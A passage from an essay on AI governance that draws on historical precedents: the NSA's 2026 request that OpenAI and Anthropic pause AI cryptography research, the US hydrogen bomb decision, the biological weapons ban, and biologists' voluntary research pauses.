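Eighty years after the vote, the US government again tried to slow the spread of a dangerous discovery. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the government, and the NSA then asked them to pause such research. According to heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted only small, clearly defined teams to do this work, in close coordination with its staff.

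In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, took the statement to mean that the research was continuing.

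The companies cited an objection to slowing down that the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had published the day before. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger, because people learn which systems they can trust. She favours careful disclosure. But she thinks nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would hold back defenders without stopping their adversaries.

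The history of the bomb mostly supports her on this point. The weaknesses have always been there for anyone to find, as the neutrons were in 1939. A foreign laboratory needs only a good enough model, not uranium, to look for them. It may have to wait, though, for a model as good as the unreleased ones that made these discoveries.

The NSA has a better argument for secrecy than Groves had, however, because a short delay in 2026 would give people time to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that the companies say the findings do not affect. There was no defence against the bomb to prepare in 1945. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. If secrecy lasts a year, it will protect everyone who has switched by then, except for any old messages that spies have already recorded and may later decrypt.

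This is a reason to keep the results secret, which the companies have agreed to do. It is a weaker reason to stop the research, since defenders also need to know what else is broken. The strongest argument for a pause is that spies could steal each new weakness a company finds, and these two companies reportedly cannot keep out a determined intelligence service.

Some information has already got out. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that rumours that AI companies were withholding such discoveries spread before the official warnings, and that some of the rumours were greatly exaggerated. Then Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery. The companies added that the weaknesses had nothing to do with post-quantum standards or with Anthropic's recent papers on lattice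 cryptography. Foreign researchers therefore know, as Flerov did, that there is something to find, and they also know some places they need not look. But the government could hardly have persuaded people to replace their encryption without telling them that something was wrong with it.

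## Whether rivals hold back when one power does: the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1955

The Baruch Plan had already failed when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which uses an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei and could be about a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. Physicists had worked on the theory for seven years, mostly at low priority, and still had no workable design. The United States could therefore decide against developing the weapon while nobody had it, and most of its weapons advisers thought it should do so even if Stalin went ahead.

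### The advisers' refusal

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine met on 29 and 30 October, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, and none would endorse it. They did, however, give a concerted effort a "better than even chance" of producing the bomb within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

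The committee objected to the damage the bomb would do. Designers could make it bigger by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, so only the weight an aircraft could carry limited its power. One bomb might devastate hundreds of square miles. Few military targets are that large, so the committee expected any use of the bomb to kill enormous numbers of civilians.

The eight disagreed about how firm the refusal should be. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote in a majority annex that "a super bomb should never be produced". They hoped that refusing would set an example to other countries, but they did not rely on this. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building a Super, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its "large stock of atomic bombs".

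Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the hydrogen bomb even more strongly, as "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors. A country would have to test its bomb to be confident that it worked, and instruments would very probably detect a rival that was far enough along to test. American aircraft had picked up debris from the Soviet atomic test only weeks earlier. If a country broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

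The two annexes differed most over what to do if the Soviets went ahead. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), Fermi reluctantly concluded that America would then have to build the bomb too, while Oppenheimer and Conant opposed it even then. In terms of Katzke and Futerman's game, the majority thought that holding back alone was hardly worse than both sides racing, so the United States could hold back without trusting Stalin.

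The same report urged the commission to study new plants for making bomb material and to develop atomic bombs for the battlefield, and it supported tests of "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient. So the report did not recommend "unilateral disarmament", the term Pentagon officials now use for a slowdown in AI.

The claim that atomic bombs were enough of a deterrent depended on this expansion. As late as 1947, the United States had no atomic bombs assembled and ready, and only a few aircraft that could carry one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It had about 170 bombs by the end of 1949 and about 2,400 by the end of 1955, when the Soviet Union had perhaps 200. The majority's argument was therefore weak for a war in 1949, but much stronger for the years in which the Soviets might have had a hydrogen bomb.

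### The case for going ahead

Most of the leading scientists changed sides at least once. Oppenheimer and Fermi had recommended in 1944 that the government pursue the Super after the war. Edward Teller, who had led the early theoretical work, was the most consistent supporter. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the Super was possible, they could not prevent it and could only "retard its completion by some years".

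Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, made a similar case to Truman in November 1949. He thought the United States should never unilaterally give up a weapon that an enemy could be expected to have, and he doubted that a government of atheists would hold back for moral reasons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not. They added that other countries might see an American refusal to build it as a first step towards giving up all atomic weapons.

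Herbert York, a physicist and former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the bomb's advocates believed the Soviets would build one sooner or later. They thought an American refusal would make the country a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. The chemist Harold Urey unhappily agreed. In a remark quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), he said, "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race," because Americans would lose their liberties with it.

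A majority of the commissioners agreed with their advisers. The commission normally decided about new weapons itself, after consulting the Pentagon, but it told Truman that it could not finally resolve this question. Its report is in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked for advice. He reportedly asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided within minutes to go ahead. He announced the decision the same day.

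The advocates were right that the Soviets would eventually build a hydrogen bomb, but the majority had already allowed for this, so it does not settle the argument. The two sides disagreed mainly about what Stalin could do with one that he could not do with atomic bombs. The majority considered retaliation after an attack but said little about a crisis in which Soviet leaders threatened to use the bigger weapon and America's allies lost their nerve. The Joint Chiefs took that danger more seriously.

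Oppenheimer's advice against the hydrogen bomb contributed to the loss of his security clearance in 1954. At his hearing, he first said that his opposition had not been permanent. He then admitted that the majority annex opposed the programme itself and not only a crash effort, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

### Bush's proposal to postpone the first test

The United States had a second chance to wait in 1952. By then Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a design that worked, in which an atomic bomb compresses and ignites a separate charge of fusion fuel. The first full test was due that autumn. Vannevar Bush was serving with Oppenheimer on a State Department panel on disarmament.

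On 6 May Bush suggested that the United States could offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. Americans would learn whether the Soviets kept their word without inspecting Soviet territory. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that he meant this as an illustration, not a firm proposal. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that it would undermine the American position that verification had to come first in any disarmament agreement.

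Bush pressed harder during the summer and urged Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, to postpone the test. It was due just before the presidential election, and Bush thought the next president should decide. He also thought a ban on tests was the only agreement the Soviets might accept, and that the American test would end any chance of one. Truman's advisers turned him down, and the test went ahead on 1 November, three days before Eisenhower won the election.

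A delay would have been less risky for the United States in 1952 than in 1949. By then it had a working design and a device that was almost ready, so it could have tested soon after catching the Soviets breaking an agreement. During the delay, its scientists could have worked on a version small enough for an aircraft to carry.

But the two governments might well have quarrelled over what counted as a hydrogen bomb. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a weapon that got part of its power from fusion. American physicists who studied the debris disputed that it was a hydrogen bomb, according to History News Network's *A Hydrogen Bomb by Any Other Name*. A pledge that did not define boosted atomic bombs could have collapsed at the first Soviet test.

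### The tests

The main tests of hydrogen bombs, and of weapons that competed with them or led to them, were these (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons):

| Date | Country | Test | Type | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1951 | US | George | Fusion experiment | 225 kilotons |
| May 1951 | US | Item | Boosted atomic bomb | 46 kilotons |
| 1 November 1952 | US | Mike | Two-stage hydrogen device, far too heavy for an aircraft | 10 megatons |
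| November 1952 | US | King | Atomic bomb without fusion | 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | USSR | RDS-6s, or "Layer Cake" | Single-stage bomb using some fusion | 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | US | Bravo | Two-stage hydrogen bomb | 15 megatons |
| 6 November 1955 | USSR | RDS-27 | Layer Cake without tritium | 250 kilotons |
| 22 November 1955 | USSR | RDS-37 | Two-stage hydrogen bomb | 1.6 megatons |

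Mike is more fairly compared with RDS-37, which the Soviets tested three years later, than with the Layer Cake, which they tested nine months later. People who defend Truman's decision often cite the nine-month gap. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) puts the Layer Cake's power at 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. But the Layer Cake was weaker than King, and its design could not reach the megaton range, as the nuclear history blog Restricted Data points out. Even counting only bombs that an aircraft could carry, the Soviets were about 20 months behind.

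### What drove the Soviet programme

When York wrote in 1975, he believed that both countries had started high-priority programmes at about the same time. Soviet records opened since then give a clearer sequence. The physicist German Goncharov, who helped design RDS-37, used them for *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996).

Spies' reports on American work began to reach Moscow in 1945, and a small Soviet group was studying the theory by June 1946. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed description of an American design. Stalin's government responded in June with orders to investigate whether such a bomb was feasible. It also brought in a new team that included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov, who thought of the Layer Cake that autumn.

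Soviet leaders took Fuchs's papers as proof of an intensive American effort and reacted accordingly, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. At the time, the Super was a low priority in the United States, and the Americans had not yet decided to race to build it.

By June 1949 Soviet scientists had drawn up plans for further work, but Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the atomic project, made no new decisions about the hydrogen bomb for months. Within four days of Truman's announcement, a Soviet committee was discussing the bomb, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered its scientists to build it, as Goncharov shows in a companion article, *The Race Accelerates*.

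So an American refusal in 1949 could not have kept the idea from Stalin, whose scientists already had it, but it might have delayed the Soviet order to build a hydrogen bomb. The timing suggests that Truman's announcement prompted that order, though Beria might not have waited long without it. His scientists had just finished their first atomic bomb, and in December 1949 the head of their laboratory had ordered his staff to recruit more theorists for the hydrogen bomb.

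Sakharov did not think restraint would have worked. In his memoirs, published in 1990, he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have stopped them. He thought that if the Americans had stopped work, the Soviet leaders would have taken this for a trick or a weakness to exploit. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article on the memoirs, notes that he specifically dismissed Fermi and Rabi's idea of an agreement.

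Sakharov was in a good position to judge the mood of the programme, and as a famous dissident he had no reason to defend Stalin. But in January 1950 he was a 28-year-old theorist who had not yet moved to the weapons laboratory, and he took no part in Beria's decisions. He also had a personal interest in the question, because he had justified his own work by the danger of an American monopoly, as Physics Today's *Sakharov Gorbachev and nuclear reductions* points out. Even so, his testimony is the best available on how Stalin's government would have understood American restraint. The committee's advice would have made it easy to suspect the United States, which would have renounced the Super while testing boosted bombs and making tritium, a fuel for both.

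The American tests also spurred the Soviets on. A month after Mike, Beria told his scientists to make every effort to finish the Layer Cake. Bravo had a greater effect, because accounts of the explosion convinced Soviet physicists that an efficient design existed and that it was neither of their original designs. In March and April 1954 they worked out that radiation from an atomic bomb could compress a separate fusion charge, which was the key to the American design. Richard Garwin (2021), who designed the Mike device, thinks Mike ensured that the Soviets would test a true hydrogen bomb.

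Goncharov's documents make it unlikely that Mike also revealed the method, although some researchers believe it did. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that the fallout may have shown the Soviets that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed, and recalls that Bush and Oppenheimer had worried about this. But in November 1953, a year after Mike, the Soviet government ordered a larger single-stage bomb, and in January 1954 Sakharov and a colleague proposed a two-stage design in which hot gas, not radiation, did the compressing. They would be unlikely to have done so if they had learned the method from Mike's debris.

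### What waiting would have cost

York expanded his article into a book, *The Advisors*, and in both he asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and Stalin had ignored it. He assumed that the United States would have improved its atomic bombs, tested King by November 1952, detected the Soviet test of August 1953 and then started a crash programme of its own.

In the worst case that York found plausible, the Soviets would still have tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955. If the Americans had started in August 1953 and taken about 33 months, as they had from Truman's decision to Mike, they would have tested in the spring of 1956. York thought they might have been quicker, because they would have had better computers and results from the boosting tests, and he put the date between September 1955 and April 1956. The United States would have been at most about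 five months behind. He thought a gap of a few months would not have mattered, since a country usually needs years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons.

York thought it more likely that, without the Mike test to prompt them, the Soviets would have taken until after the first American test to develop the bomb. He also thought Eisenhower and Khrushchev might have agreed to stop before either country had it. He put the chance of this better outcome at much less than even but thought it worth a small risk.

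His argument about atomic bombs is stronger than it may seem, because the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than the bomb's yield, roughly as the yield raised to the power of ⅔. This fits the estimate in the majority annex that a Super with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would damage 20 to 100 times the area. Mike had 20 times the yield of King, so it would have destroyed about 20<sup>⅔</sup>, or 7.4, times the area. Eight bombs like King could therefore have done as much blast damage as Mike. They would have needed more aircraft and much more uranium, but the United States had both.

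The Soviet records support York on the effect of American tests, but they also point to a worse case than he considered. Fuchs's papers of 1948 described using radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a small fusion charge, an idea close to the one Teller and Ulam later used. Soviet physicists treated that part as a backup and did not analyse it. If they had analysed it, they might have found the two-stage design by 1951 and tested it in 1953. An American programme that began only after that test could have been more than two years behind. The United States would then have depended almost entirely on atomic bombs for its security. It had about 1,200 of them by the end of 1953, and the Soviet Union had about 120. The American stockpile was probably enough to deter an attack, though a president might have found two years of Soviet threats hard to bear.

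Detection worked as Fermi and Rabi had expected. The United States collected debris from the Soviet test of August 1953, and a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had analysed it by September. But this method can only detect bombs that are tested. The Soviets finished an atomic bomb of several hundred kilotons in early 1953 and never tested it. They could trust it without a test because, unlike a first hydrogen bomb, it extended a design they had already proved.

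The precedent therefore supports only the claim that waiting can carry little risk for a country whose existing weapons would still deter a rival that got the new one first, provided that the country can detect the rival's test in time to respond. Both conditions held for the United States in the early 1950s. A Soviet hydrogen bomb could not have protected Moscow from American atomic bombs, and the Soviets would have had to test their first one before relying on it. The majority's argument did not depend on Stalin following an American example, and there is little reason to think that he would have.

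## Whether a ban survives without inspection: biological weapons since 1969

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which use living organisms or their poisons to cause disease, without waiting for any other country to do the same. He had accepted an argument similar to the one Truman rejected twenty years earlier, when advisers urged him to do without the hydrogen bomb. In 1972 governments agreed on a treaty that bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

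### A cheap weapon for poorer enemies

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, supplied much of the reasoning. In 1963 he took a summer job at the US arms control agency and visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland. As he recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, a colonel showed him a seven-storey building with fake windows, where the army made anthrax spores in a 10,000-gallon tank. Meselson asked why, and the colonel said anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

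Meselson thought the low cost of biological weapons was the best possible reason to stop developing them. He reasoned that the United States was safer because few countries could afford weapons that destroy whole cities, and he compared a cheap weapon of this kind to a hydrogen bomb that cost a dollar. By 1966 he was arguing in public that American policy could only encourage other countries to develop chemical and biological weapons, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Meselson Says US Policy Spurs Propagation* (1966).

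Meselson finished *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (1969) two months before Nixon's decision. He argued that a light aircraft could carry enough germs to kill people across several thousand square miles. The United States would gain almost nothing from such a weapon, because its nuclear forces could already destroy any enemy's population. But a poorer country would gain a great deal, since a germ weapon that could threaten a large city was much simpler and cheaper to build than a nuclear one. If the new Non-Proliferation Treaty kept such countries from getting nuclear weapons, germs would be the obvious alternative.

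No country without nuclear weapons seemed to have built germ weapons yet, but American tests and factories made others wonder whether somebody meant to use them. The main American interest was therefore to keep other countries from acquiring such weapons. Meselson later asked in PBS's *Plague War*, "Why pioneer it for other people?" Critics of military AI now make a similar argument against paying to build the first dangerous model.

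Senators had tested this reasoning in April 1969, in a hearing that Meselson edited for publication in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. William Fulbright asked whether the Soviets could explode anthrax over the East Coast. Meselson answered that the victims would take days to fall ill and that germs would not damage any missiles, so the United States could retaliate with everything it had. Stuart Symington objected that Americans might not know who had attacked them. Meselson replied that no attacker could count on that, though he conceded that smaller attacks were more realistic. Clifford Case then suggested that a country without nuclear weapons might want germs as a deterrent. Meselson agreed, which meant that his argument gave only nuclear powers a good reason to abstain.

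Nixon's renunciation also came rather late. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists seven germs and toxins that the army had stocked by the end of the 1960s, along with bomblets and spray tanks to deliver them. In 1968 the army tested some of its weapons in the Pacific on ships carrying caged animals, and infected monkeys very effectively. Books and articles had described the programme, and the government itself announced the agents and munitions when it shut the programme down. Nixon could not erase what had already been learned and published, but he could stop further work. This mattered because in 1973 biologists learned to transfer genes from one organism to another, and an active American programme would surely have tried to use the technique.

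Meselson was inconsistent about how well the weapons worked. In 1969 he told the senators that nobody could say whether an anthrax bomb would work. Much later he told PBS that no knowledgeable person he knew had ever doubted that such weapons could kill people. He called their uselessness a myth, though "a good myth" because people who believed it were less likely to build them. In 1969 he may have meant only that nobody could predict the result of a particular attack. Whether the weapons worked matters to anyone who treats 1969 as a precedent, because giving up a useless weapon takes very little restraint.

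### What the armed forces wanted to keep

Supporters of the programme thought germs could do things that nuclear weapons could not. In 1964 a retired general who had run it said that spraying brucellosis, a disease that usually disables people without killing them, over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Meselson's own paper described a scenario in which enemy troops had trapped a large American force. American aircraft might slow the enemy's advance long enough to rescue the force by spreading a disabling disease behind enemy lines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted to continue offensive research, so that a rival's discovery would not surprise them and the United States could answer a germ attack in kind.

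The case for germs that disable rather than kill was the hardest to dismiss, because a president might have preferred them to a nuclear strike. Meselson answered that such germs might kill far more people than planned, or disable too few to matter. The same factories could also make lethal germs, so a country that kept the disabling kind could hardly ask others to give up the lethal kind. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who had pointed out that "no gas" is simple and unambiguous, while partial rules about gas raise many questions. Scharre and Lamberth later found much the same pattern in the history of arms control, where complete bans have lasted longer than complicated ones.

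Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, started the review that settled the matter. According to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, he asked for a study in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of chemical and biological weapons, which the Vietnam War had made unpopular. The president's science advisers recommended destroying the stockpile. By November, Laird wanted to keep only research for defence and to guard against technological surprise, which put him at odds with the Joint Chiefs.

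Nixon announced that the United States would give up all use of biological weapons and destroy its stocks. In a speech reprinted in Dilemma X's *Remembering yesteryear* (2013), he said this would not leave the country open to surprise by an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints", because American intelligence would keep watching. He also hoped to set an example. He kept chemical weapons but renounced using them first. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) told officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare", so that nobody would confuse the chemical programme with the biological one he was ending.

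*A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002), a history of the renunciation, describes how the administration decided in 1970 what to do about toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The army had 23,000 cartridges of one toxin, botulinum. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, suggested banning only those that came from living organisms and allowing chemists to make the same substances. Meselson sent Kissinger a memo opposing any exception. In it he quoted a newspaper editorial whose writer asked how the president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". Nixon banned all toxins, whether they came from living organisms or were made by chemists.

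Meselson says Kissinger told him afterwards that Nixon had cared only about the part of the memo on the president's credibility. This is a second-hand memory from more than fifty years ago, but it fits the documents. The day after the November announcement, Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff on how Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved it. The strategic argument had made the weapons look expendable, and Nixon saw that giving them up would be popular.

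### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had already drafted a treaty, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It came into force in March 1975 and now has almost 190 parties. Parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons, and must destroy any they have. The convention bans any type or quantity of germs that has no peaceful or protective purpose, rather than listing forbidden ones, and also bans equipment for delivering them in war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of biological weapons.

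Because legality depends on purpose, the same vial of anthrax can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. The convention also does not ban building factories that could make weapons later, which Meselson calls a loophole. It provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and three others have a veto. In 2022 Russia made the first formal complaint, against the United States and Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate.

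The United States lost little by accepting the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention without inspections. It had already given up its own biological weapons and still had nuclear forces to deter a biological attack. Nixon's case for giving up these weapons, like Oppenheimer and Conant's 1949 case against developing the hydrogen bomb, therefore did not depend on trusting Moscow.

### The Soviet programme

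In the early 1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Alongside the military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and the Marburg virus. Its scientists also tried to use genetic engineering, then new, to make antibiotic-resistant germs.

In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores. The Harvard Crimson's *Chemical Warfare Fears Misplaced, Meselson Says* puts the deaths at almost 70. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but outside experts could not settle the matter, and Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible for much of the 1980s. Early in the 1990s he and the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led a team that mapped where the victims had been and found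 that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak, and Russia declared to the other parties that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme.

Nobody outside Russia knows exactly why the Soviets continued their biological weapons programme. Meselson offers three guesses. Soviet leaders may have thought the American renunciation was a trick to keep them behind, as Sakharov thought Stalin would have seen American restraint over the hydrogen bomb. They may have believed the renunciation but wanted biological weapons anyway, to make up for weaknesses elsewhere in their forces. Or the programme may have continued without much attention from senior leaders, as he says the American one had for 15 years.

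The United States gave the Soviets some grounds for suspicion. According to Wampler's account, the CIA secretly kept a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, despite Nixon's order. Congress exposed this in 1975. Biopreparat already existed by then, so the scandal may have confirmed Soviet suspicions but could not have prompted the organisation's creation. False reports from the FBI may have done more harm. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote that the bureau had used double agents around 1970 to persuade Moscow that American germ work was continuing in secret.

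When a ban has no inspection, governments have to guess whether others are complying, and they have wrongly suspected some countries and wrongly trusted others. After the First World War, France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all feared that Germany was secretly preparing germ weapons, but Hitler disliked them and rejected all advice to develop them.

### The failed inspection protocol

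After Yeltsin's admission, governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and factories and admit visitors. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush refused to support it, and the talks collapsed. American officials doubted that the protocol could catch cheats, and feared that visitors would interfere with defensive research and learn companies' secrets.

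Meselson blames a misunderstanding for part of the opposition. The drug industry's lobby had assumed that companies would hate inspections, but Roy Vagelos, the former head of Merck, told Meselson over lunch that he would welcome them. A drug's price depends mostly on research and trials, so an inspector who saw how a factory made it would learn little of value. The United States had pulled out by the time they spoke. But Vagelos was only one executive, and he opposed inspections of research laboratories, where a country could hide a small weapons programme much more easily than in a factory.

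Defensive research caused concern partly because inspectors might not be able to tell it from offensive work. Nixon's order allowed offensive work if it was necessary for defence. In the 1990s the Pentagon secretly built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert to see how easily terrorists could do the same. Critics thought this broke the convention, while the government said it was purely defensive. An inspector could have confirmed the presence of the equipment but not its purpose.

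Inspections in the Soviet Union and Iraq support some of the American doubts. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, after one of the organisation's directors had defected. They left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts denied it and they could not prove it. In Iraq, UN inspectors with far more power than the protocol would have granted needed four years to obtain an admission. Still, inspectors in both countries found enough to justify further questions, and a programme as large as Biopreparat would have been very hard to hide from regular visitors. The protocol would probably have been much better at detecting a programme on the Soviet scale than a small laboratory. The treaty on chemical weapons, by contrast, has had inspectors since 1997.

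Governments are still trying to agree on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2022 they set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification (CBW Events, *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2025). In September 2025 Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but did not explain how the system would work. The working group's ninth session ended on 21 August 2026 with only a short procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), and the secretariat issued another revision of the main draft six days later. That left one session before a deadline in December.

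The agenda has since grown. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel and risks that AI makes worse. The paper may be right about the threats, but each addition is another issue on which 190 governments could disagree.

### Failure or success

The case that the ban failed begins with the Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, which broke it almost at once on an enormous scale and got away with it for about two decades. South Africa, also a party, ran a secret programme in the 1980s. Iraq filled bombs with biological agents after signing but before ratifying. American intelligence did not provide the protection Nixon had promised. It suspected Soviet cheating but did not grasp the size of Biopreparat, the Soviet programme, until insiders defected. For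 governments that cheated or were suspected of cheating, the convention's main effect may have been to make them hide their work.

Yet no government today says that it has biological weapons or wants them, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons and most boast of it. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of having secret biological weapons programmes, and both deny it. Meselson believes that many countries would have had vigorous programmes if the United States had not ended its own, and that it could not have asked them to stop while it still had one. He cannot prove this. Germs act slowly and unpredictably, so many generals might have ignored them even without a treaty.

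The two readings depend on different goals. The convention was meant to disarm its parties, but it failed to do so in the most important case. Meselson had the narrower goal of keeping a cheap way to kill the population of a city from spreading to poor states and small groups, and a secret programme spreads its methods less than an open one does. Biopreparat could not publish its results, sell its products or display them in parades. When it fell apart in the 1990s, many people feared that its scientists would go to work for other governments. Meselson told PBS that he knew of none who had, though he had no systematic knowledge.

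Small groups have not found the weapon as cheap as he feared, either. The American programme had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and employed thousands of technical staff. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo but harmed nobody, because it used a harmless vaccine strain. The anthrax letters of 2001, by contrast, killed five Americans. The powder closely resembled what the army had once made, and the FBI eventually blamed a scientist at Fort Detrick's defensive laboratory, who had died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the knowledge and material came from the kind of defensive research that Nixon had allowed to continue.

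The American decision to give up biological weapons was sound even though the Soviet Union did not follow its example. Soviet anthrax could not have disarmed the United States, and a matching American stock would not have made Americans safer from it. Soviet cheating did the most harm to the residents of Sverdlovsk.

### When biologists stop themselves

Biologists have also restrained their own research without a treaty, and usually without considering rival armies. They could do this because they largely agreed about the danger and depended on the same journals and public grants. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study whose cases include genetic engineering, likewise treats lasting agreement on norms as a condition for governing a technology.

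| Restraint | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA pause | Some experiments that combined genes from different organisms | July 1974 to February 1975 |
| Bird flu pause | Experiments to make H5N1 flu spread more easily among mammals | January 2012 to January 2013 |
| US funding pause | New federal money for making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017 |
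| Trump's order | Federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" | From May 2025 |
| Mirror-life warning | Work towards mirror-image bacteria | From December 2024 |

The first pause began when Paul Berg and ten other American biologists asked their colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. Western laboratories seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. Soviet biologists also attended, but work on recombinant DNA continued in the Soviet Union during the pause, and Biopreparat was just starting up. The pause gave the scientists the time they had asked for to make their own laboratories safer, but they had no means of stopping a weapons programme.

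Gain-of-function research gives a germ new abilities, such as spreading through the air, often to learn what a natural epidemic might do. Flu researchers paused some of this work for 60 days in 2012, then extended the pause to a year. The US government's pause in 2014 went further because it cut off funding, though officials later allowed some projects to continue. In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a system for reviewing each risky proposal. In May 2025 Trump suspended federal funding again and ordered a new policy within 120 days, but officials missed the deadline. None of these measures bound foreign laboratories that did not need American money, and the funding pauses did not forbid private work.

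Mirror life is the one case in which biologists have tried to stop something before anyone could make it. The molecules in living things have a left- or right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread almost unchecked through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought building one would take at least ten years and asked funders not to pay for the work. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

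At follow-up meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers argued about how early to stop. Mirror-image molecules on their own are harmless and may make long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, which assembles proteins, would help companies produce such drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Adamala and her colleagues have given up very little so far, since nobody was close to success, but drug companies that relied on mirror ribosomes would have much more to lose.

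## Whether scientists and companies can hold a government back

The biologists who paused their own research mostly agreed about the danger, but a scientist or company that refuses to work on a weapon usually has competitors who are willing to help. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, for example, the other physicists finished the bomb without him.

In *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1947) refused a much smaller request. A researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company had asked for a paper Wiener wrote for the government during the war. Wiener answered that since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought that spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that somebody would use the weapon. He did not expect to publish anything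 more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

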